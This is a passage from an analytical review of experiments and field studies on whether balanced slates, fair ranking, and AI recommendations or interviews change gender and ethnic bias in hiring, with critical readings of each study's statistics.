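The size of this loss is uncertain. The researchers had data on only 528 applicants, and instead of keeping a separate test set they used cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on most of the data and tests it on the rest. They caution that the results may overstate how well the models would work on new people.

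The fairer model's lower accuracy also had little effect on the professionals who received its advice. If they followed the advice on about one pair in ten, a model that was seven points less accurate would lower their own accuracy by less than one point. In fact, they earned no more with either model than without one. A team that seldom follows its model's advice loses little accuracy when the model is made fairer, but it also gains little fairness.

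### Accurate about what?

Accuracy in these hiring experiments means matching an answer that the researchers chose: an occupation label, a score on an addition task or, in McLaughlin and Spiess's game, an invented ability. None of the researchers tracked how candidates performed in an actual job.

What counts as the right answer affects whether accuracy and fairness conflict. On Peng and colleagues' slates, half of the surgeons and half of the physicians were women, so treating "he" as a sign of a surgeon only made a model less accurate. Outside the experiment, most surgeons are men, so the same association could make a model more accurate. In the Joint Research Centre data, gender and nationality seem to have helped the models predict who would do well at sums, so bias probably made them more accurate.

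An occupation label has the advantage of not depending on a manager's opinion. Employers who train models on their own records often have only such opinions to use as labels. Suppose 100 women and 100 men at a firm are good at their jobs, but managers have rated all of the men and only 80 of the women as good. A model that reproduces the ratings perfectly would pick those 100 men and 80 women. It would have a true positive rate of 1 and no gender gap when measured against the ratings, but a rate of 0.90 and a gap of −0.20 when measured against people's actual work. A recruiter who overrode it to hire the other 20 women would make the team fairer and better, but the firm's records would count those hires as mistakes.

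## Whether changing the slate or its order removes bias

A recruitment tool can influence a choice without recommending anyone, because it determines which candidates a recruiter sees and in what order. The list of suggestions at Jobindex, which Kaya and Bogers studied, influences recruiters this way. An employer could therefore try to make choices fairer by changing the list, without trying to change how recruiters choose. A better list should remove bias that comes from the display, but if the bias comes from the recruiter, the same preference will shape the choices from the new list.

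### Balanced slates in 14 professions

Peng and colleagues separated these causes in their 2019 experiment by assigning the candidates' genders at random. They wrote eight fictional biographies for each of 14 professions, with similar education and experience, and used pilot tests to remove any that people picked too often or too rarely. Participants on Mechanical Turk saw the eight biographies for one profession in random order and ranked the four people they would recommend to a friend. Two, four or six of the eight had women's names and pronouns, and about 100 people judged each gender mix in each profession.

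The same biography belonged to a woman on some slates and a man on others, so a consistent preference for one gender had to come from the choosers. The table shows the results from balanced slates for eight of the 14 professions. A result of 50% means no bias.

| Profession | Women in the workforce | Women among the four picks | Women among first choices | p-value for the four picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
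| Obstetrician-gynaecologist | 57% | 60% | 59% | <.001 |
| Nanny | 94% | 58% | 53% | <.001 |
| Dermatologist | 49% | 45% | 45% | .013 |
| Urologist | 9% | 47% | 53% | .005 |
| Administrative assistant | 72% | 54% | 59% | .30 |
| Software engineer | 19% | 53% | 47% | .46 |
| Orthopaedic surgeon | 5% | 47% | 54% | .09 |
| Plumber | 3.5% | 50% | 46% | .51 |

Choosers showed no significant bias in ten professions, including plumbing and orthopaedic surgery, where almost everyone is a man. Peng and colleagues conclude that balancing the slate can correct bias in many professions. But in at least seven of the ten, choosers showed no significant bias on the unbalanced slates either. They picked women roughly in proportion to the number on the slate. Balancing the slate got more women chosen, but it didn't change how anyone judged them, because there was no detectable prejudice to correct. (With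 400 picks per profession, a true share of 53% would usually go undetected.)

Participants still preferred female gynaecologists after balancing. Sixteen of the 100 participants picked four women, whereas only one or two would be expected to do so by chance, and men were selected at 0.66 times the rate of women. Participants also favoured women as nannies. The paper's text groups dermatologists and urologists with these two professions, but its figures show that participants leaned towards men when choosing dermatologists and urologists. The evidence for this is weaker, because nearly all of the result for urologists comes from six participants who picked four men, and neither result would remain statistically significant after a simple correction for testing 14 professions.

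Putting more men on the slate did not remove the preference for female gynaecologists and nannies. Unbalanced slates also seemed to bring out some new biases. When six of the eight candidates were women, for example, male participants picked fewer female urologists and dermatologists than expected. Peng and colleagues report five results of this kind, but they tested 14 professions on two unbalanced slates, separately for male and female participants, so chance alone would produce about three.

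The preference for female gynaecologists and nannies came mainly from female choosers. In some other professions, male and female choosers had opposite gender biases, so the average looked unbiased. An employer whose recruiters are mostly of one gender could therefore see a bias in a job where the experiment found none overall.

Peng and colleagues also suggest that people are less biased in their first choice than in their later ones. That may be true for nannies, but for gynaecologists, women made up 59% of first choices and 60% of all four picks. The 59% isn't statistically significant because it is based on a quarter as many picks.

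### When unbiased managers hire fewer women

A balanced shortlist can lead to unequal hiring even if the hiring manager has no bias. Suppose 700 men and 300 women apply for a job, with the same spread of ability, and a tool shortlists the best 50 of each. The shortlist contains the top 7% of the men and the top 17% of the women, so the men on it are better on average. If the manager judges people exactly as the tool does and hires the best ten, about seven will be men, the same as without balancing. If the manager's judgements are unrelated to the tool's, about five will be men.

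Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, estimated the size of this effect from about 799,000 applications to eight American technology companies. They trained one model to predict the companies' screening decisions and another to predict the managers' decisions at the first interview. The correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.43. They then simulated equal shortlists for jobs in which women were a minority of applicants, assuming that managers had no gender bias:

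| Jobs | Women among applicants | Women on the shortlist | Women among those who pass the first interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Engineering and technical | 23% | 50% | 36% |

An employer who saw women's share fall from 50% to 41% might blame managers for a prejudice they didn't have. Parasurama and Ipeirotis suggest shortlisting women whom the manager is likely to rate as highly as the men. In their simulations, this policy did better than an ordinary equal shortlist. No company tried it, and managers might respond in ways the simulations don't include.

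This effect can't explain the preference for female gynaecologists, because Peng and colleagues used the same biographies for female and male candidates. With real candidates, whose biographies differ, an unequal result from a balanced slate is much harder to interpret.

### How fair ranking works

People usually read a list from the top and may stop before the end. Researchers call the resulting advantage for candidates near the top position bias, and fair ranking tries to share that advantage between groups. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, estimate the attention, or exposure, that each place receives with a standard formula:

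exposure at place j = 1 ÷ log₂(1 + j)

First place counts as 1, second as 0.63, third as 0.50 and sixth as 0.36. In their example, three men and three women apply for a software engineering job. The share of employers who would find each applicant suitable falls in steps of one percentage point, from 80% for the first man to 75% for the last woman. A tool that sorts by suitability puts all three men on top. The men's average exposure is then 0.71 and the women's 0.39, or 45% less, although their average suitability differs by only three points. (The paper gives the loss as 30%, which doesn't match its formula.)

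A fair ranking can give both groups the same average exposure, for instance by showing different orders to different employers. It can also make exposure proportional to suitability. In a similar example, equal exposure lowered the researchers' measure of the list's usefulness to employers by less than half a percent.

Singh and Joachims link exposure to results with a simple model of clicks:

chance of a click = chance that someone examines the candidate × chance that they find the candidate suitable

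If this is right, equal exposure gives equally suitable groups equal results. But an employer's prejudice can lower the second term, and changing the order doesn't correct that. Singh and Joachims note that biased employers might be why the women in their example have slightly lower suitability, but they don't address the problem.

LinkedIn tested fair ranking on its recruitment service in 2018. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) reports that the share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%, with no significant change in how many messages recruiters sent or candidates accepted. LinkedIn then introduced fair ranking for all users of the service, but the paper doesn't report whether recruiters contacted more women.

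### Fair ranking in simulated hiring

*Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) tested whether LinkedIn's method changes whom people choose. The method sets a minimum number of places for each group at every point down the list. With a target of 42% women, for example, at least one of the first three candidates and two of the first five must be women.

The researchers took three lists of workers from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, with most of the women in the bottom half. On Mechanical Turk, 1,079 participants picked four people in order of preference for each of three jobs. They saw the candidates in TaskRabbit's order, a random order or the fair order, which put the women second, fourth and sixth. Other participants saw the same profiles with the genders swapped, so that the three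 women became men.

| Job | Women among first choices, TaskRabbit order | Women among first choices, fair order | Women among four picks, TaskRabbit order | Women among four picks, random order | Women among four picks, fair order | Men among four picks, fair order, genders swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10.3% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% | 30.9% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% | 27.6% |
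| Shopping | 20.7% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% | 28.7% |

The fair order greatly increased women's share of first choices but raised their share of all four picks by less. For moving and shopping, a random order produced most of the gain across the four picks, so much of women's disadvantage on these lists came from TaskRabbit's order. The researchers had selected lists with women near the bottom, so the gain would be smaller on a typical list. They also told participants that an algorithm had ranked the candidates partly on how likely they were to do the job successfully, which gave them a reason to trust the order.

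Swapping the candidates' genders while keeping their profiles and positions in the list the same tests the choosers' own preferences. Participants picked the three minority candidates more often when they were men than when they were women for moving jobs, but less often for the other two jobs. This difference between moving and the other jobs was statistically significant, and Sühr and colleagues found no sign that its size depended on the order of the list.

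The fair order increased women's share of the four picks most in moving jobs, but their share remained lower than in the other jobs because it started lower. This is a more accurate reading than the researchers' conclusion that fair ranking works less well when employers have a persistent gender preference, as in moving jobs.

The effect of the fair order also depended on the candidates' records. On the list where the men had completed far more tasks, it raised women's share of the four picks for the moving job only from 16.5% to 18.4%. On a list where the women's records were similar to the men's, women's share rose from 11.9% to 21.6%. In about 12% of a sample of 100 detailed comments, participants said they had tried to balance the genders on their own. Some people said they had made up for favouring one gender in one job by favouring the other in the next.

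### European and non-European candidates

Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed test of fair ranking in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* They recruited 142 people in Europe through Prolific and asked each to fill shortlists for ten jobs. Participants saw 10 or 20 candidates and chose one or three. Some saw full profiles, and others had to click for details. Half read that an AI had selected the candidates from 100 applicants.

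Half of the candidates had European names and half had names from countries such as Nigeria, Pakistan and Turkey. Some of the candidates with non-European names had worked and studied only in Europe, so only their names set them apart. The others were recent migrants with foreign employers and universities, and they described their experience in less common terms, such as "line operator" for a factory operative. Other people rated every profile from 1 to 5 with names and organisations hidden.

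The researchers used these ratings to make three orders. For one, they ranked everyone together by rating. For the other two, they ranked each group separately and merged the lists. Each place had an 80% chance of going to a European in one merged order and a 20% chance in the other.

They measured both exposure and results:

exposure difference = (European exposure − non-European exposure) ÷ total exposure of both groups

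disparity = (European shortlisting rate − non-European shortlisting rate) ÷ the higher of the two rates

When Europeans are ahead, the disparity is 1 minus the selection-rate ratio, so a disparity of 0.12 means a ratio of 0.88.

### How far down the list people looked

About a quarter of the picks came from the bottom half of the list, though the share varied with the task. If order made no difference, the share would be half.

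| Comparison | Picks from the bottom half | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Similar candidates / varied candidates | 31% / 18% | <.0001 |
| Full profiles / details after a click | 27% / 22% | .0007 |
| 10 candidates / 20 candidates | 26% / 23% | .06 |
| Shortlist of three / shortlist of one | 26% / 23% | .07 |
| No mention of AI / told that an AI chose the list | 25% / 24% | .4 |

Telling people that an AI had chosen the candidates made no detectable difference. How much the candidates differed had the largest effect, but that effect isn't purely position bias. When candidates vary in quality and the better ones are nearer the top, a careful reader will also pick from the top. The difference between full and collapsed profiles is better evidence about attention, because the candidates were the same in both conditions.

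### Equal exposure, unequal shortlists

| Order | Disparity, all tasks | Disparity, strong position bias | Disparity, weak position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| By rating | 0.12 | 0.19 | – |
| Europeans favoured | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Non-Europeans favoured | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Ranking candidates by rating gave Europeans and non-Europeans nearly equal exposure, but participants still shortlisted Europeans more often (p = .004). An order that favoured non-Europeans gave them much more exposure, but participants shortlisted them only as often as Europeans.

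Fabris and colleagues sorted the tasks into strong and weak position bias according to where in the list people's picks had come from, so some of the 0.41 disparity is unsurprising. (The paper's definition swaps the two groups, but the results make sense only if they are switched back.) If people pick from the top of a list that has Europeans at the top, they will pick Europeans. But putting non-Europeans at the top produced a disparity of 0.02, when it should have produced about −0.41 if only position mattered.

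The researchers explain this with attention discrimination, in which recruiters read a profile closely only if they expect it to be good enough. In their account, a low place in the list and a foreign background both lower that expectation, so a high place compensates for the background without giving the candidate an advantage. When the task encourages people to look at more profiles, they read more of them closely and the disparity shrinks.

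The figures also fit a simpler account, in which choices already favour Europeans and changing the order shifts them by the same amount in either direction. Across all tasks, the disparity starts at 0.12 and each change of order moves it by about 0.10. When position bias is strong, it starts at about 0.2 and moves by about 0.2. Promotion may therefore help non-Europeans as much as it helps Europeans. It is unclear why the starting point is so much higher when position bias is strong. The reason could be limited attention or the greater variety of candidates in many of those tasks.

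### Which candidates lost out

Participants shortlisted 17% of the European candidates and 18% of the non-Europeans who had lived in Europe for a long time, but only 12% of the recent migrants. If the two non-European groups were about equal in size, their average rate was 15%, which gives a disparity of 0.12. The lower rate for recent migrants can therefore account for the whole gap, and a foreign name alone made no visible difference.

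It's unclear how much of the recent migrants' disadvantage was due to prejudice. The researchers designed the migrants' qualifications to match the other candidates', but raters who couldn't see names or organisations still scored the migrants lower than the long-term residents (3.04 compared with 3.28, p = .02), probably because of the unfamiliar wording. Participants may have reacted to that wording, to the foreign employers and universities, or to both.

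Fabris and colleagues also interviewed 12 recruiters while they worked through three of the jobs. Most read from the top down, and some used the first strong candidate as a standard for judging the rest. Four preferred people who already lived near the company, and one of these said relocation is "usually risky and costly". Others worried about language or local regulations. One thought that people from poorer countries would work harder for less pay. Four said that neither rank nor background would affect their choice, but they may act differently at work, and some may have had anti-discrimination training.

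These assumptions affect what happens after a recruiter sees a candidate, which exposure doesn't measure. Suppose recruiters examine half of the candidates in each group, then shortlist 40% of the Europeans and 30% of the recent migrants they examine. Exposure is equal, but the shortlisting rates are 20% and 15%. To equalise these rates by changing only the order, recruiters would have to examine two thirds of the migrants while still examining half of the Europeans. Exposure in the experiment was also an estimate based on each candidate's place on the list. Nobody recorded what participants looked at, so groups with equal estimated exposure may have received unequal attention.

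### When the slate is enough

Changing the slate or its order removes bias when choosers would treat the candidates alike, and one group loses out because it is missing from the list or too far down it. This was the case for software engineers in the 2019 experiment and for much of women's disadvantage on the TaskRabbit lists. When choosers want a particular kind of person for the job, as with gynaecologists and movers, their preference remains. In the 2022 experiment, people without advice still favoured women as paralegals and teachers when the slates were balanced.

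An employer can offset such a preference by including more candidates from the less favoured group, but individual candidates still won't have equal chances. If choosers kept the preference they showed for female gynaecologists and saw five men and three women, they would pick almost as many women as men. Each woman would have about a 62% chance of being picked, and each man about 43%.

Employers can test whether the gap comes from the ranking or from recruiters' responses to names by showing some recruiters the list in random order and others the list without names. If random order closes the gap, the ranking was the cause, but if only hiding names closes it, recruiters were responding to the names. Hiding names would probably have done little for the recent migrants in Fabris and colleagues' experiment, because their employers, universities and wording would still have set them apart.

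## Whether the results hold in real recruitment

Working recruiters have more experience than most participants in the experiments, and they usually choose from a much larger pool of candidates. The largest study of how they use AI suggestions comes from Jobindex, the Danish job portal, whose recruiters can start with a model's list of candidates or search for themselves from the start.

### Recruiters with and without the list

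Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs that Jobindex recruiters completed between April 2023 and July 2025. For every job, the model compared the advert with the CVs in the database and suggested 100 candidates. Recruiters looked at the suggestions in 37,070 jobs and skipped them in 21,695. In both cases they could search the database themselves.

The table shows women's selection rate divided by men's. To represent the model alone, the researchers took its highest-ranked suggestions for each job, matching the number of candidates the recruiter had contacted.

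| Who chose | Selection-rate ratio, women to men |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list | 0.854 |
| Their picks from the list | 0.791 |
| Their picks from later searches | 0.876 |

Recruiters and the model both selected women less often than men. Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters produced fairer results than the model, and that recruiters who used the list produced the fairest results.

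The advantage of the recruiters who used the list came from their later searches. Their picks from the list had a ratio of 0.791, lower than that of recruiters who skipped it, while their picks from later searches had a ratio of 0.876. Their total was 0.854, so roughly a quarter of the people they contacted must have come from the list.

### Is the combination really the fairest?

The paper gives the difference between recruiters with and without the list as 0.063 (p < .05), but the figures in its table differ by 0.041. It also gives 0.063 for the difference between later searches and recruiters who skipped the list, which is correct (0.876 − 0.813). The first 0.063 is probably a copying error, and it's unclear whether the p-value applies to the 0.041 difference.

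A bigger problem is that recruiters decided for themselves when to use the list, often based on how hard the job looked and which industry it was in. The two sets of jobs therefore differ, and the model's own suggestions offer a way to see by how much, because the same model ranked candidates for both. Its ratio was 0.710 for the jobs in which recruiters used the list and 0.699 for all jobs. For the skipped jobs, it must have been about 0.68:

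(37,070 × 0.710 + 21,695 × 0.680) ÷ 58,765 ≈ 0.699

| | List skipped | List used |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | about 0.68 | 0.710 |
| Recruiters | 0.813 | 0.854 |
| Recruiters' ratio ÷ model's ratio | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Recruiters improved on the model by the same factor whether or not they looked at its suggestions. The calculation is rough because ratios don't average exactly, but it suggests that most of the 0.041 comes from the choice of jobs.

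Recruiters who used the list also didn't treat women more favourably once they had a CV in front of them. From viewing to contacting, the ratio rose by a factor of 1.16 with the list and 1.18 without it. The ratio was already higher among the people viewed by recruiters who used the list, at 0.734 compared with 0.687 for those who skipped it, so any advantage for women came from who appeared on recruiters' screens.

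Kaya and Bogers suggest that looking at the recommendations improved recruiters' later searches. But recruiters who have already taken several suitable men from the list have fewer left to find, so their later searches would turn up more women even if they searched as before. The comparison is also uneven because it sets these later searches against the whole process in jobs where recruiters skipped the list, and those recruiters may also find more women towards the end of their search. Jobindex could find out whether the recommendations have this effect by hiding the list for a random half of its jobs.

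### Parity with everyone in the database

Kaya and Bogers define their ratio for qualified candidates, but in these results they count every CV that was online that month as qualified. An electrician's CV therefore affects the ratio for a nursing vacancy, and the kinds of jobs that employers advertise can change the ratio even when there is no bias.

Suppose a database holds equal numbers of women and men in two fields of the same size. Women have 30% of the CVs in one field and 70% in the other, and recruiters contact people in each field in exactly those proportions. If 60% of the contacts are for jobs in the male-dominated field:

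women's share of contacts = 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.46

selection-rate ratio = 0.46 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 0.85

If 63% of the contacts are in that field, the ratio is 0.81. Shifting the mix of jobs by three percentage points is enough to reproduce the whole difference between recruiters who used the list and those who skipped it.

The mix of jobs can't easily explain why women did worse overall, though. Kaya and Bogers compared contacts with CVs in each of 87 job categories, and men had the higher selection rate in 85% of them. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 in childcare, where women have 64% of the CVs. It was 1.39 for executives and board members, where men have 75% of the CVs. These figures combine jobs with and without the list, and they don't adjust for differences in experience within a category.

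Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from recruiters, so the researchers worked out gender from candidates' earlier answers and first names. Recruiters could still react to clues such as a career break or a type of education.

Fairer lists did not get fewer positive replies from the people contacted. The correlation between a job's ratio and its share of positive replies was 0.067, close to zero. This is some evidence against a conflict between fairness and quality, though Kaya works for Jobindex, and a positive reply only shows that a candidate is interested. Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired.

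### When AI scores the candidates itself

*A Brave New World of Hiring* compared AI with professional recruiters. Avery and colleagues, who also ran the experiment on AI scores and tech evaluators, worked with Edwin Ip to advertise three real tech jobs in the United States, and received 3,296 applications. They randomly assigned applicants to a live online interview, a recorded interview with set questions and no interviewer, or no interview. They also randomised whether applicants with recorded interviews expected AI or people to assess them.

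A commercial AI tool and four recruiters then separately scored 1,019 recorded interviews. The tool read only transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the answers and so could usually tell whether the applicant was a woman. The recruiters never saw the tool's scores.

The AI scored women 0.25 standard deviations higher than men (p < .001), while the recruiters scored them 0.11 lower (p = .08). Women were 41% of the applicants with scores, 52% of the AI's top quarter and 37% of the recruiters' top quarter. Selection rates were closer to parity in the recruiters' top quarter, where women's rate was about 0.84 of men's, than in the AI's, where men's rate was about 0.65 of women's.

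The paper reports an even larger difference in the top tenth, where women were 58% of the AI's choices and still 37% of the recruiters'. That comparison is misleading because the recruiters gave so many people the same high mark that their "top tenth" contained about a quarter of the applicants.

Whether the AI was right to prefer women depends on how good the applicants were. A year later, the researchers looked them up on LinkedIn. Applicants whom the AI scored one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. With both scores in one regression, the figures were 6.8 and 0.9, and the difference was significant only at the 10% level. The AI was clearly better at predicting who held a senior position, but the researchers had not registered that test in advance.

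The AI's scores probably contained more information than the recruiters', and they predicted outcomes about equally well for women and men. However, the outcome was finding a job somewhere, which doesn't show that an applicant would have done this one well. The interview platform also serves more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies, so similar scores may have influenced which applicants found work.

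The interview format affected who was available to choose. Only 40% of applicants completed a recorded interview, compared with 68% for a live one, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded kind. This gap was almost the same when applicants expected an AI assessor. In the team's earlier experiment, AI assessment had raised women's completion rate and lowered men's. Applicants in that experiment typed their answers, which could explain the difference, but an employer can't count on AI assessment to attract women.

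### When AI interviews and people decide

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm, randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The voice agent asked questions from the same guide that the recruiters used, but did not recommend anyone. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and the applicant's test results, and decided whom to hire.

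| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% |

All three differences are statistically significant. In each group, 82% of those who started were still employed a month later, so the firm hired more people without losing a larger share of them. A revised version of the study, *Voice AI in Firms* by Jabarian and Henkel (2026), also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

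The AI interviews covered more topics, and recruiters rated them slightly higher than the ones they conducted themselves. But when deciding on an offer, recruiters gave ratings of AI interviews 30% to 50% less weight, depending on the analysis, and relied more on the language test. Recruiters who doubt information from an AI may therefore turn to other evidence, which could be fairer or less fair than the AI's.

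The study offers little evidence on hiring bias. The main results combine women and men, so they don't show whether the AI interviews changed women's chances of an offer. In a survey of applicants, 3.3% of those interviewed by AI felt the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a person (p = .02). Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* presents this as a sign that the AI avoided some biases. The AI may have treated applicants better, but only 14% of those invited completed the survey, and applicants can't see how recruiters judged them afterwards.

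Jabarian accepted an unpaid position as the firm's chief AI economist after the study ended. The firm had no role in the analysis.

### When recruiters see an AI's report

*Better Together* reports the field experiment closest to the laboratory ones. On the recruitment platform micro1, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to one of two groups of recruiters. One group saw the applicant's résumé and a computer-generated score for it. The other also saw the AI's report on the interview, which rated each skill and gave an overall score out of 100. Both groups picked a fixed number of finalists. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists without knowing which group had picked them.

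The report clearly influenced the recruiters. Finalists chosen with it had résumé scores about 5.6 points lower than those chosen without it, but were about twice as likely to have at least a mid-level rating on every skill. The managers passed 46% of them, compared with 29% of the other finalists (p = .03). The estimate is imprecise because there were only 140 finalists, and passing an interview is not the same as performing well at work. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1.

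This design could show whether advice changes bias, but *Better Together* doesn't compare the gender gaps of the two groups of recruiters. Its results by gender are about the applicants. In a second experiment, for example, women were slightly more likely than men to drop out before completing the AI interview. With about 70 finalists on each side, a comparison of the recruiters could reliably detect only a change of more than 20 percentage points in women's share of finalists.

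| Study | What the AI did | Who chose | What the researchers or firm randomised | Comparison of women and men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaya and Bogers | Suggested candidates | Recruiters | Nothing | Rates of contact |
| Avery and colleagues | Scored interviews separately | AI and recruiters, on separate hypothetical shortlists | Interview format and expected assessor | Scores and shortlists |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Conducted interviews | Recruiters | Interviewer | Reported discrimination |
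| *Better Together* | Conducted interviews and rated skills | Recruiters, then a hiring manager | Whether recruiters saw the AI's report | None between the groups of recruiters |

None of the four studies both randomised advice to recruiters and compared the resulting gender gaps. The experiment by Avery and colleagues shows what might happen if an employer replaced its recruiters' scores with an AI's. If recruiters saw the AI's scores but could ignore them, the shortlist could resemble either of the experiment's two shortlists, or fall outside the range between them if recruiters followed the advice selectively.

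### How recruitment differs from the laboratory

The stakes are higher in real recruitment, but each choice between candidates often matters less. Jobindex recruiters contact 15 to 25 people per job, and the call-centre recruiters judged each applicant against a standard, with no fixed number of places. If two candidates seem equally good, these recruiters can often choose both. Participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues had to leave out one of four similar candidates, which gave the AI's ticks and crosses unusual influence. Their results are more relevant to shortlists of a fixed length, like those in *Better Together*.

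Professional experience doesn't seem to determine how much people rely on AI. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment followed advice on about one pair in ten, while the recruiters on micro1 changed their shortlists considerably. Whether the AI gives people new information may matter more than their experience. The micro1 recruiters received evidence about skills that a résumé doesn't reveal, whereas the professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment received grades based on facts they could already see.

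Recruiters who use a tool repeatedly may learn its weaknesses. At Jobindex, the ratio for recruiters who used the list rose over the 27 months, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that they were learning. However, the ratio in the model's own suggestions for these jobs also rose, although nobody retrained the model. A change in the jobs or the database would explain both increases.

Recruiters can also become less consistent over a long day of repeated judgements, which an experiment that shows each person only one slate of candidates would miss. In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, the four recruiters gave higher scores later in the day, and those later scores were worse predictors of who found a new job.

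The hardest difference to account for between the experiments and real recruitment is whether people could see a candidate's identity. Laboratory participants usually saw a name, a pronoun or a photograph. Recruiters at Jobindex did not, so their results can't be compared with the gender gaps in those experiments. Differences between Jobindex recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the ratio, but this is limited evidence that their preferences were similar. Recruiters with opposite preferences would have similar results if they couldn't tell who was a woman. With so few contacts per job, chance would also hide many differences between them.

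### Which laboratory findings hold up?

The recruiters who scored recorded interviews rated women slightly lower than men, as did the evaluators who saw names in the team's earlier experiment. The gaps were similar, at 0.11 and 0.15 standard deviations. The newer gap is not quite statistically significant, and women's answers may have differed from men's, so this result modestly supports the laboratory finding.

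The results from Jobindex count against the strongest version of the claim that people adopt a model's bias. For the jobs in which recruiters used the list, the ratio among all 100 suggestions was 0.659. Picking from the list at random would have given about the same ratio, but the recruiters' picks had a ratio of 0.791. They chose women from the list at 1.2 times the rate at which they chose men.

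The recruiters may have reduced the imbalance without trying to. If women need stronger qualifications than men to get onto the model's list, the women on it will be better qualified on average, and recruiters who judge everyone alike will choose more of them. The list still reduced the number of women they picked, so some of the model's imbalance remained. Human review helped here, but Wilson and colleagues found that reviewers mostly reproduced a model's imbalance when the candidates were equally good and the reviewers had nowhere else to look.

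The field studies can't test selective adherence, because none of them recorded whether recruiters accepted advice about women and men at different rates according to their own preferences. They also can't test whether an AI score displaces a stereotype, which would require comparing recruiters' choices with and without the score when they know a candidate's gender. Finally, they can't test the finding that one model influences people more than another, because Jobindex used a single model throughout and none of the experiments gave recruiters advice from competing models.
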